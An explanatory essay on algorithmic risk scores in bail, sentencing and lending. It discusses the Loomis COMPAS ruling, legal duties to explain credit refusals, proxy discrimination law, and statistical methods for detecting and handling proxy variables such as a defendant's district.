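No direct replication seems to have appeared, and studies of real courts have measured other things. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the closest, a randomised trial in Wisconsin. Judges at bail hearings received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, for a random selection of cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They were wrong about reoffending about as often as judges who did not see it, with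 no significant difference overall or by race or gender. The review concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But a small average effect could still hide opposite effects on rich and poor defendants, as it did in the original experiment.

Evidence from Virginia also suggests that a score can affect groups differently. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* covers a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Judges gave markedly less jail time when they relied on the tool, but they also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The study concerned race, so it does not confirm the finding about poverty.

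### What Wisconsin allowed in *Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

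Loomis argued that using COMPAS had denied him due process because its maker kept the method secret, which prevented him from checking its accuracy. He also objected that it relied on data about other people and took his gender into account. The court rejected his appeal without dissent but limited how judges may use such scores.

A judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can safely live under supervision, and setting the conditions of supervision. The judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Even in decisions about supervision, the score must not be the deciding factor, and the judge has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

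The court based these limits partly on the difference between risk and blame. It reasoned that sentencing also serves deterrence and retribution, so a tool that predicts reoffending is a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. This reasoning is sound, but risk and blame are hard to separate in practice. If a low score can keep one person out of prison, a high score can leave another person there, even if the judge would never give the score as the reason.

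In a separate opinion meant to clarify the rule, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The trial judge had said that the score only reinforced the other factors and that the sentence would have been the same without it. But COMPAS is based largely on criminal history, and the answers in Loomis's report included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge had already counted that history, so the score partly repeated evidence the court already had and was not independent support.

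### Group data and the individual defendant

The court accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not "a particular high-risk individual". It gave an example from Wisconsin's corrections department. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court still held that a score can contribute to an individual sentence if the judge weighs it with everything else known about the person.

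This is partly right, because judges also generalise without a score. A judge who expects a man with 12 arrests to offend again is relying on experience with other people who have long records. But weighing a score against other facts can give the wrong answer. In the East and West court, Ben has stable housing but scores 52% because he lives in East. A judge who learns about his housing might settle on a figure between 52% and 20%. The correct figure is 20%, because the district adds no information once the judge knows a defendant's true housing. To make this correction, a judge must know what the score already includes and why it predicts the outcome.

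The court required any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to include a list of cautions. The table compares these cautions and two other concerns with what the company could achieve by publishing the full formula.

| Concern | Would publishing the formula resolve it? |
|---|---|
| The company keeps the weights secret | Yes |
| A judge may count criminal history twice | Mostly, because the judge could see what the score includes |
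| The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS uses gender | It would show how, but not whether a court should accept it |
| Some studies ask whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk | Partly, but a check also needs data on outcomes |
| Nobody had tested COMPAS on a Wisconsin population | No |
| The scores describe groups | No |
| The developers intended COMPAS for corrections staff, not sentencing | No |

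The secrecy around COMPAS did matter to the court. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to let the company behind it file a brief, which she called a mistake. She would have required trial judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would be easier with a readable model.

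DeDeo (2016) argues in *Wrong side of the tracks* that people who debate the ethics of a decision usually want to know both what it was based on and how the person being judged came to have those qualities. Methods that turn complicated decision trees into short, readable rules explain only what the decision was based on. In one of DeDeo's examples, a committee uses physical fitness to award scholarships because it helps predict which students will succeed. Fitness may be a fair reason to reward someone if it reflects determination, but if it reflects access to playgrounds, the committee is rewarding students for having wealthier parents.

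### What lenders have to tell people they refuse

Lenders mostly want to predict whether an applicant will repay, and a refusal does not accuse the applicant of anything. The applicant may still want to challenge the decision or improve the next application. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons.

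These reasons must be faithful, but they need not be causally justified. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender must disclose the factors it actually used, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

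This notice helps an applicant correct a wrong date, but it doesn't make clear whether the lender objected to a short stay or a long one. If short stays predict default only because people with unstable incomes move often, staying put would improve an applicant's score without making them more able to repay. Someone who delayed a move to a better-paid job to improve their score could end up less able to repay.

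The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, amended it twice in 2026. KPMG's (2026) list of the subjects covers data on small business lending, discrimination claims based on effects, discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, but not refusal notices.

European law requires more. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the disputed information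 to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

That would tell an applicant which way length of residence had counted. But it would still explain only the prediction, and similar statements about what would have changed a prediction led Tešić and Hahn's participants to recommend buying an office plant. A firm could reduce the risk of misleading applicants by adding that changing this factor might not affect their ability to repay.

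Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and rely on systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. They may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help someone find out that a location indicator had counted against them, but the Article doesn't expressly require anyone to establish why the indicator predicts the outcome.

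### When a prediction is reason enough

Some decisions seem to need only a good forecast. In DeDeo's example, two groups of transplant patients are prone to different complications. A doctor who knows each patient's group can choose better candidates from both without knowing why the groups differ. A court that texts reminders to people with high scores also seems not to need to know why they miss hearings, because a reminder is cheap and an unnecessary one does the recipient very little harm.

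This argument shows that the court wrongs nobody by using the district to decide who gets reminders, but not that the reminders will go to the people they would help. Suppose the East and West court can send reminders to only 500 of its 1,000 defendants. People with stable housing miss court only because they forget, and a reminder cuts the rate at which they miss it from 20% to 10%. People with unstable housing miss court for reasons that a reminder can't fix.

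| Who gets the reminders | Expected missed dates without reminders | Missed dates prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people in East | 260 | 10 |
| 500 people in West | 140 | 40 |

The court would prevent four times as many missed dates by sending the reminders to the lower-risk district. So even when an intervention is harmless, the court needs some evidence about how many missed dates it would prevent to spend its money well.

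Using prediction is easier to justify in flood insurance. An insurer that charges more in some postcodes is estimating future losses, which does not require blaming owners or changing their behaviour. Location is also close to the real cause, since a house beside a river would be less likely to flood if it stood on a hill. A postcode can still be too coarse, and an owner on high ground can reasonably object to paying for neighbours at the bottom of the slope. A survey of the ground could settle that complaint, because it is about accuracy.

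Punishment needs more than an accurate prediction to justify it, because it condemns a person for something they did. Living in the North district is not part of any offence, so it can't make an offence worse, however well it predicts further offending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted scholars who hold that a prediction should not lead to more punishment than a person morally deserves.

Defenders of risk scores can reply that judges also try to protect the public, and that a judge without a score will still guess at risk, perhaps using worse proxies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which those who did worse than an algorithm were much more likely than the better judges to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such an address wasn't a strong predictor of misconduct. This finding is a strong reason to check judges' intuitions against data, but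 it doesn't justify adding a district to the score, since it equally supports telling judges to ignore the address.

A common compromise is to let blame set the maximum punishment and use risk only to reduce it, but a court that does this still needs a good reason for treating equally blameworthy people differently. Suppose two people deserve 12 months for the same offence, and the court lets low-risk offenders serve half of that at home. If the risk score depends on district, the person from West may leave prison after six months while the person from East stays for all 12. Neither serves more than they deserve, but the person from East spends longer in prison because of their address.

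Jailing Daniel before trial falls between sending him a reminder and punishing him. No court has convicted him, so blame for the alleged offence should not decide whether he waits for trial in jail. Predicting whether he will appear matters because the court has a legitimate interest in his attendance. But jail would take away his liberty and perhaps his job, so the court should first ask whether paying his bus fare or scheduling the hearing outside his shift would be enough to get him there.

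DeDeo considers a stricter rule that would let decision-makers use only properties with a known and ethically neutral causal mechanism. This would make sense for punishment, where a mistake does serious harm. It would be too strict for flood insurance or medical screening, and it would exclude most of the variables in ordinary datasets. DeDeo acknowledges that ethical limits on algorithms may lead to more unpaid mortgages and undetected crimes.

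### When a proxy for a protected group is legally suspect

An accurate prediction may not be a legal defence if it depends on membership in a protected group. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, point out that European insurers have been barred from setting prices by sex since 2012, when a ruling by the EU's top court took effect, even if men and women differ in risk. In the United States, *Pennsylvania's Proposed, Questionably Constitutional, Risk Assessment Instrument* reports that the law professor Sonja Starr, discussing Pennsylvania's tool, told the state's sentencing commission that a statistical basis does not make different treatment by sex constitutional. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS because it made the scores more accurate, but the court did not rule on equal protection because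 Loomis had not brought that claim.

UK law treats proxies differently depending partly on how closely they match a protected group. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that using a variable with an "exact correspondence" to a protected characteristic can count as direct discrimination, as if the decision-maker had used the characteristic itself. Courts have treated both pregnancy and a state retirement age that differed for men and women as exact proxies for sex. This rule applies even if no one intended to discriminate, and EU law takes a similar approach. A lender therefore cannot avoid liability just by deleting "sex" from the data.

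Most location indicators match a group only loosely. If most but not all residents of the North belong to one ethnic minority, a lender's rule against North addresses would more likely count as indirect discrimination, which is a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender could then try to justify the rule, but that would be hard if a model that didn't use the district performed almost as well. A proxy that disadvantages no protected group may be legal even if it seems unfair. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of an algorithm that rejects loan applicants for using an Android phone, which may be legal because neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected characteristic in the UK.

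US law puts more weight on intent. A lender who chose postcodes to exclude Black applicants would be discriminating deliberately. If the lender chose them because they predicted default, and Black applicants suffered as a result, the applicants would have to rely on "disparate impact", a theory based on a rule's effects. Regulation B recognised this theory for decades, but on 22 April 2026 the CFPB published an amendment that removed it, on the grounds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the law took effect, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change.

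The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the agency's reading of the Act. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the CFPB's amendment. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the case (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Unless the courts intervene, a US lender whose postcode rule unintentionally harms a protected group faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did a year earlier, and has less reason to find out what the postcode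 is a proxy for.

Laws against using race can also fail to cover location. California requires prosecutors to make an initial decision about charges from police reports with names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how well a model could predict the arrested person's race from these edited reports. When they also removed locations and further physical details, such as hairstyles, 43.1% of the remaining signal about race disappeared. Because they removed both together, this figure does not show how much of the signal came from location.

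## How to find a proxy in a model and what to do about it

Walia and colleagues removed locations and further physical details from California's already edited police reports, but more than half of the signal about race that the earlier edits had left was still there. Deleting a suspicious variable is therefore a poor first step. A court that finds a district in its decision tree should first find out what the district stands for, which it can do in part with records it already has.

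### Ask what links the variable to the outcome

People who know the area, such as clerks, defence lawyers and defendants, can suggest why living in the North district might be associated with missed court dates. Each explanation should come with a prediction about something else that should be true if it is right. Otherwise the list proves little, because people can think of a plausible explanation for almost any pattern.

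| Possible link | What else should be true | What should narrow the gap between districts |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure shift work | Shift workers miss daytime hearings wherever they live | Evening hearings |
| No bus to the courthouse | North residents with cars appear as often as people elsewhere | A new bus line |
| Clerks who log late arrivals as absences | The security desk's log shows people arriving on days they "missed" | New instructions for the clerks |
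| Chance | The gap disappears in next year's cases | Nothing in particular |

The court can drop a suggestion that fails its test, but one that passes is still only a candidate because several links may operate at once.

### Measure the suspected cause better

Suppose the list points to something the court records badly, such as housing in the East and West court. Because the housing field contains errors, the gap of 24 percentage points between East and West doesn't vanish when we compare defendants whose files show the same housing. This is true even if the district is only a proxy for housing.

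| How often the housing field is right | Gap between East and West among people with the same entry |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 24.0 points |
| 70% (the original court) | 21.4 points |
| 80% | 17.6 points |
| 90% | 11.2 points |
| 95% | 6.4 points |
| 99% | 1.5 points |
| 100% | 0 |

The district has no effect of its own in any of these rows. The original court would still find a gap of 21 points among people recorded as having the same housing, and could easily conclude that the district matters for some other reason. The court can test this by checking whether the gap shrinks as the housing record improves. If staff interviewed 400 defendants and established their true housing, the typical sampling error in the remaining gap would be between 5 and 6 points, small enough to distinguish a gap of 0 from one of 21.

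The interviews would also show how often the field is wrong, and the court could use that error rate to correct its other records. The field lists 62% of East residents as having unstable housing. If x is the true share and the field is right 70% of the time, then 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.62, so x is 80%.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how easily researchers make this mistake. In their example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced this to 0.33, and adjusting for the measured temperature reduced it to −0.02. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times and adjusted for the ratings, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of the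 runs.

More data makes this mistake more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni examined a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. They calculated that when only 40% of the variation in each measure reflects the real thing, the rate is 19% in one setting with 300 cases and 76% in another with 30,000, even though the correlations in the larger dataset were weaker. They also reported that false alarms peak when measurements are moderately good, which would mean that a court could make the problem worse by improving its measurements only partly. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* repeats the derivation without assuming that both variables are equally well measured, and concludes that this peak is an artefact. In the East and West court, every improvement in the field narrows the gap.

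Because a large sample makes even a tiny gap statistically significant, the court should look at the gap's size. *Epidemiological Methods* recommends a measure called the number needed to take, which is 1 divided by the gap. With a gap of 24 points, the court would have to take about four people each from East and West to find one more missed date in the East group. With a gap of 1.5 points, it would have to take about 67 from each.

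If the gap vanishes, that is evidence, but not proof, that the district is a proxy. The gap would also vanish if short lets in East made people's housing unstable, because the district would then be a cause that acts through housing. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* explains that a relationship may shrink when a third variable enters a model, either because that variable distorted the relationship or because it is a step on the causal path. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, the analyst must assume a causal model before starting the analysis.

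The third variable may be an effect of the outcome. If clerks write "unstable" in the files of people who have already missed their hearing, adjusting for that entry partly adjusts for the missed hearing. The court should therefore use housing information recorded before the hearing.

### Compare places, periods and near-tied trees

Suppose a city programme reduces the share of East residents with unstable housing from 80% to 50%. East's rate of missed dates falls from 52% to 40%, while the rates among people with unstable and stable housing stay at 60% and 20%. If the link between district and missed dates changes while the link between housing and missed dates stays the same, district probably predicted missed dates because it was related to housing.

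This check can fail in both directions. A proxy may predict well for decades if rents in the East stay low. A real cause can have different effects in different places, as smaller classes did in Tennessee and California. Changes that affect only one of the suspected links are more informative. If a bus line opens and attendance in the North improves at once, the journey was probably part of the problem. If the city redraws a boundary so that a street in the North becomes part of the next district, and its residents' attendance stays the same, the district's name has no effect, though the place still might.

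The court can also use software such as TreeFARMS to list the near-tied trees, then look for one that predicts equally well without the district. If there is one, the court doesn't need the district for accuracy. If every good tree uses the district, the district may be a cause, or the real cause may be missing or badly recorded, as in the original East and West court.

### Search the tree for a protected trait

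A court may worry more specifically that the tree uses a variable as a stand-in for ethnicity or another trait it should ignore. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that searches for such stand-ins in decision trees, rule lists, linear models and random forests. For every part of the model, such as a question in a tree or a whole branch, the program computes two numbers.

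*Association* measures how closely the part's answer X matches the trait Z:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty left about X when Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose 80% of East residents and 20% of West residents belong to an ethnic minority. Knowing a person's district then leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about their group, and the reverse is also true. The joint uncertainty is 1.72 bits, so the association is 1 − 1.44/1.72 = 0.16. (A low number on this scale can therefore describe quite a good match.)

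The formula counts both directions because a one-way measure would flag nearly every model. With enough inputs, someone could predict almost any trait from a person's whole file.

The *influence* of a part is the chance that the prediction changes when the part's answer is replaced with another randomly chosen person's and everything else about the case stays the same. In the tree that asks only about the district, the swap changes the district half the time, and the prediction changes whenever the district does, so the influence is 0.5. In the tree that predicts a missed date only for East residents whose files list unstable housing, the district affects the prediction only for the half of defendants with that entry, so its influence is 0.25.

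The search and repair go like this:

1. The analyst names the trait and chooses a threshold for each measure.
2. The program cuts out each part of the model in turn and computes its association with the trait and its influence on the prediction.
3. It reports every part that reaches both thresholds.
4. A person decides whether each reported use is acceptable.
5. For an unacceptable one, the program tries replacing that part, or something near it, with a constant. It keeps the replacement that costs the least accuracy while bringing one of the two measures down to its threshold.
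6. It searches again until no unacceptable use remains.

Looking only at a model's predictions would miss some of these cases. In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, a retailer advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest that they are pregnant. To hide this, it also sends the adverts to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at adverts. The adverts as a whole have no association with pregnancy, but the decision tree still contains the question about purchases.

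Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use depends on how the model is written. The drawback is that two trees that make identical predictions can get different results. But they prove that no definition based purely on what a model computes can meet four reasonable requirements at once. Roughly, these are that using the trait itself counts as proxy use, that replacing the trait with a perfect predictor of it still counts, that adding an unused input makes no difference, and that inputs unrelated to the trait never count.

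Their main test used about 48,000 records derived from the US census. They trained a tree to predict high income without using marital status, and the program found that the tree was using "relationship status", which gives almost the same information in finer detail. When they deleted that variable and retrained the tree, its predictions had little association with marital status, but one branch contained a new proxy that combined an age of 31 or younger, one particular sex and a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. Repairing that branch left most of the tree unchanged.

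*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, used the same data with gender as the trait. The tree began with relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair left relationship status in the tree but gave it much less influence.

Step 4 matters because some proxies are good reasons for a prediction. In a model that predicted which students might get poor grades, the program reported short study time as a proxy for alcohol use. Datta and colleagues judged this acceptable, since study time is plainly relevant to grades. They also hid a small decision tree that predicted drinking inside a tree that predicted grades, and the program found it every time. The repair changed more predictions when the hidden tree had more influence.

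The program can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination, and it requires full access to the model. Its most important limit here is that it can compare parts of the model only with traits that someone has named and recorded. If nobody has recorded the defendants' housing, the program cannot report that the district stands for it. The court could interview a sample of defendants and run the same search with true housing as the trait. The district matches true housing for 80% of people, so the association would again be 0.16, but this number would not show which one causes the other.

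*What is Proxy Discrimination?* warns that so many variables have some association with a protected trait that an auditor could go "proxy fishing". Whether a model uses a proxy *because* the trait is unavailable is a separate question in the paper. An analyst can test this by adding the missing variable and retraining the model. In the East and West court, a tree that receives true housing stops using the district. The test is less useful for methods such as ridge regression, which tend to keep every correlated variable.

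### Look for patterns that reverse within groups

In Simpson's paradox, a comparison points one way in the whole population and the opposite way in every subgroup. *The Forest or the Trees?* (Shmueli and Yahav, 2014) uses decision trees to look for it. The analyst picks a suspected cause X, an outcome Y and a possible confounder Z (a variable that may distort the comparison), then grows a full tree that predicts Y from X and Z.

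| What the tree splits on | Can Z reverse the pattern between X and Y? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| X only | No |
| Z only | No |
| X first, then Z | No |
| Z first, then X | Possibly |

For yes-or-no variables, they prove that a reversal can occur only if Z separates the outcomes more sharply than X does, in which case the tree splits on Z first. In their example of 326 murder cases, courts sentenced 11.9% of white defendants and 10.2% of Black defendants to death. But when the victim was white, the rates were 12.6% for white defendants and 17.5% for Black defendants, and when the victim was Black, 0% and 5.8%. The overall rate was about 14% when the victim was white and 5% when the victim was Black, a much larger gap than between white and Black defendants, so the tree splits on the victim's race first.

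A corrected tree, which splits only where a statistical test finds a clear difference, stopped after splitting on the victim's race. Shmueli and Yahav conclude that the reversal does not generalise beyond these cases, but it would be safer to say that 326 cases were too few to show that it does.

With many possible confounders, a full tree becomes unwieldy. Their solution is to stop growing each branch as soon as it splits on X, then check whether the pattern reverses there. They tried this on a survey of 9,500 users of India's passport service. People who had applied online reported paying bribes to the police more often than people who had applied offline (48% against 42%). In one group of Cochin users who found the process clear, the pattern reversed, with 52% of online applicants and 88% of offline applicants reporting bribes. These groups were found by searching the data, so some reversals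 could have arisen by chance, and a fresh sample would be a better test than a p-value from the same data.

A reversal is a strong sign that the overall pattern is misleading, but many proxies never produce one. In the original East and West court, a tree with the district as X and the housing field as Z splits on the district first. The method correctly rules out a reversal, since the gap only shrinks from 24 points to 21, but the district is still a pure proxy. Shmueli and Yahav, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, hold that even when a pattern does reverse, you can't tell from the figures which version to act on, because that depends on which variables cause which.

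### What the remedies cost

Once the court has good reason to think the district is a proxy, it has several options. The table starts from the most accurate tree in the original court, which predicts a missed date for East residents whose files list unstable housing. An added assumption is that the files name the police station that handled each case, and that the station matches the district for 95% of people.

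| What the court does | Correct predictions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tree | 63.8% | An address still affects the prediction |
| Records everyone's housing without error | 70% | Careful interviews, and more private information on file |
| Raises the housing field's accuracy to 90% | 66.6% | Some interviews, and the best tree still uses the district |
| Deletes the district but not the station | 63.3% | Almost nothing changes |
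| Deletes the district and the station | 60% | The tree predicts that everyone will appear |

Collecting data on the missing cause is the best remedy if the court can afford it, because it improves the predictions and gives the judge a better reason. The model may still use the proxy, though, if the new data has too many errors. The most accurate tree stops using the district only when the housing field is right for more than about 92% of people.

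Deleting the district and retraining the tree changes the prediction for only 25 of every 1,000 defendants, because the new tree uses the police station instead. The same thing happened with relationship status in the census data, except that the replacement there was a combination of three variables that few people would have suspected. According to *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, leaving out a proxy is enough if no causal path leads from it to any variable still in the model. The police station violates this condition because where people live affects which station handles their case.

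The court could instead constrain the tree, for example by requiring it to split on housing before district. This would not change any predictions, so accuracy would stay the same. A judge would see housing at the top of the tree, but two people with the same housing entry could still get different predictions because of their addresses.

Unlike deletion, editing the finished tree can't create a new proxy, because the tree isn't retrained. But an edit may leave little of a short tree. If the court used the repair program on its two-question tree, the best constant answer to "Does the defendant live in East?" would be no, and the tree would then predict that everyone will appear.

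Editing a model may also require knowledge that the data don't contain. Doctors could remove the rule that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia, but the model would then treat asthmatic patients like everyone else. Someone would still have to estimate how dangerous it is to send them home.

If a suitable near-tied tree exists, the court can switch to it without losing accuracy. When the housing field was right for 80% of people, the court could switch from district to housing, although 32% of defendants got a different prediction. The original court has no such tree. If it can't collect better data either, it has to either drop the prediction or keep the proxy and label it clearly. A labelled proxy may be good enough for planning staff numbers or sending harmless reminders, but the small gain in accuracy is a weak reason to keep it when deciding whether to jail someone.

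### Fit the model to the effect of an action

These remedies only improve the prediction of who will miss a court date. To learn whether a place in a housing programme would help a particular defendant, the court needs a model of the programme's effect. *Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees* (Kim and Bastani, 2019) proposes a way to train readable models for this purpose.

The quantity to estimate is

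τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x],

where Y₁ is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y₀ is the outcome without it, and x stands for the recorded facts about the person. The difficulty is that nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. Kim and Bastani get around this in stages:

1. They train a neural network on ordinary records to predict outcomes with and without the treatment. Its training makes the treated and untreated groups look alike inside the network, which reduces the distortion that arises when, say, sicker patients get more drugs.
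2. The network estimates both outcomes for every person in the data.
3. They train a decision tree, or another readable model, on this completed dataset, in which everyone appears once with the treatment and once without it, much as if a lottery had assigned it.
4. The tree's estimate of the effect is its prediction with the treatment minus its prediction without it.

The tree's error has a proven upper limit that depends on how closely the tree imitates the network, how well the network predicts the observed outcomes, and how much the treated and untreated groups still differ inside the network.

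The guarantee assumes no hidden confounding, written (Y₁, Y₀) ⊥ T | X. This means that among people with the same recorded facts, who gets the treatment T is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. If caseworkers gave housing places to the defendants who seemed most determined to attend, and nobody recorded their determination, the tree's estimate of the housing's effect would include the effect of determination. Kim and Bastani acknowledge that this assumption often fails and often can't be checked. They suggest that later work could use instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment. A lottery for housing places would be an example.

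They tested the method on two datasets. The first covers 747 children and their mothers from an infant health programme, with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. The second covers 3,212 people, some of whom took part in a job training programme. For the second dataset, the table shows how many people would be without work if each model decided who got the training.

| Model | Error in effects on children, usual training | Error, new method | Without work, usual training | Without work, new method |
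|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART tree, three levels | 4.93 | 4.46 | 28.5% | 24.1% |
| CART tree, six levels | 4.31 | 3.67 | 27.1% | 24.1% |
| Honest tree, five levels | 4.10 | 3.76 | 21.6% | 23.5% |

(An "honest" tree uses half of the data to choose its splits and the other half to estimate the effects.)

On the first dataset, the new method helped every type of model tested. But the neural network's error was only 0.93, so the trees that imitated it lost most of what it had learned. On the job training data, the method helped CART but made most of the other models slightly worse. The network did no better there than some simple models, and a tree that imitates it can't be expected to improve on it.

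Even an accurate tree of treatment effects supports causal claims only about the treatment, not about the variables it splits on. Suppose a housing programme cuts the risk of missing court by 40 percentage points for people with unstable housing and does nothing for everyone else. If 80% of people in East and 20% in West have unstable housing, the average benefit is 32 points in East and 8 in West, and a tree without good housing data may split on the district. The programme does more good in East, but the district is still a proxy for who needs housing.

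### Train the model on a causal graph

A recent alternative is to draw a graph of the causal relationships first and let each model use only the direct causes of what it predicts. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* takes this approach and reports large gains on what-if questions in a simulated factory. The method needs a separate model for every variable that has a cause in the graph. To answer a what-if question, the analyst sets one variable and passes the predictions along the arrows until they reach the outcome.

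According to the paper, the graph can come from experts in the field, from algorithms that infer causes from data, or from both, with the experts checking what the algorithms produce. For the East and West court, the experts would be people who know why tenants move to East and what landlords there offer, and few of them are likely to be data scientists. They could draw an arrow from housing to district or from district to housing, and the same records would fit both graphs. The model will predict that moving everyone in East to West leaves 52% of them missing court if the arrow runs from housing to district, and 28% if it runs from district to housing.

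The paper's tests used the correct graphs, and it leaves the effect of wrong ones to future research. It accepts that nobody can fully verify a graph in practice, but argues that drawing one at least makes the assumptions visible. This is an advantage because a defence lawyer can then dispute an arrow.

A method can be called "causal" even if nobody has supplied a causal graph. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, for example, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) find ranges of inputs that cause a model to give a certain output, but state that they are not modelling causes in the real world.

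### A label for the district rule

If the original court keeps its two-question tree, it should tell judges what they can and cannot infer from the district. In the experiments on disclosure, a reminder about correlation stopped people from giving bad advice, but loan reviewers recognised a biased proxy only when they learned what it stood for. A label should therefore name the suspected cause and give the judge a way to check it. No experiment has tested the label below, which assumes that staff have already interviewed a sample of defendants about their housing.

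| Part of the label | Wording |
|---|---|
| The rule | The tree predicts a missed date if the defendant lives in East and the file lists unstable housing. |
| What it predicts | Of every 100 past defendants who fitted this rule, 56 missed a date and 44 appeared. Of every 100 others, 33 missed a date. |
| What it does not explain | The rule does not show that living in East makes people miss court. In our interviews, people with the same housing missed court about equally often in both districts. We do not know whether unstable housing brings people to East or renting in East makes their housing unstable. |
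| What to ask next | Is the defendant's housing really unstable? About 10 of every 100 people who fit the rule have stable housing. If it is stable, the risk is about 20%. If it is unstable, the risk is about 60%, in either district. Do the court's letters reach the defendant? What would make it easier to attend? |
| What not to use it for | Do not use this rule to judge blame, set the length of a sentence or advise anyone to move. |
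| When to check it again | After a housing programme, a change to the district's boundaries or a change in how clerks record housing or absences. |

If Ben's file wrongly listed his housing as unstable, the judge could correct his estimated risk from 56% to 20% by asking the first of these questions.
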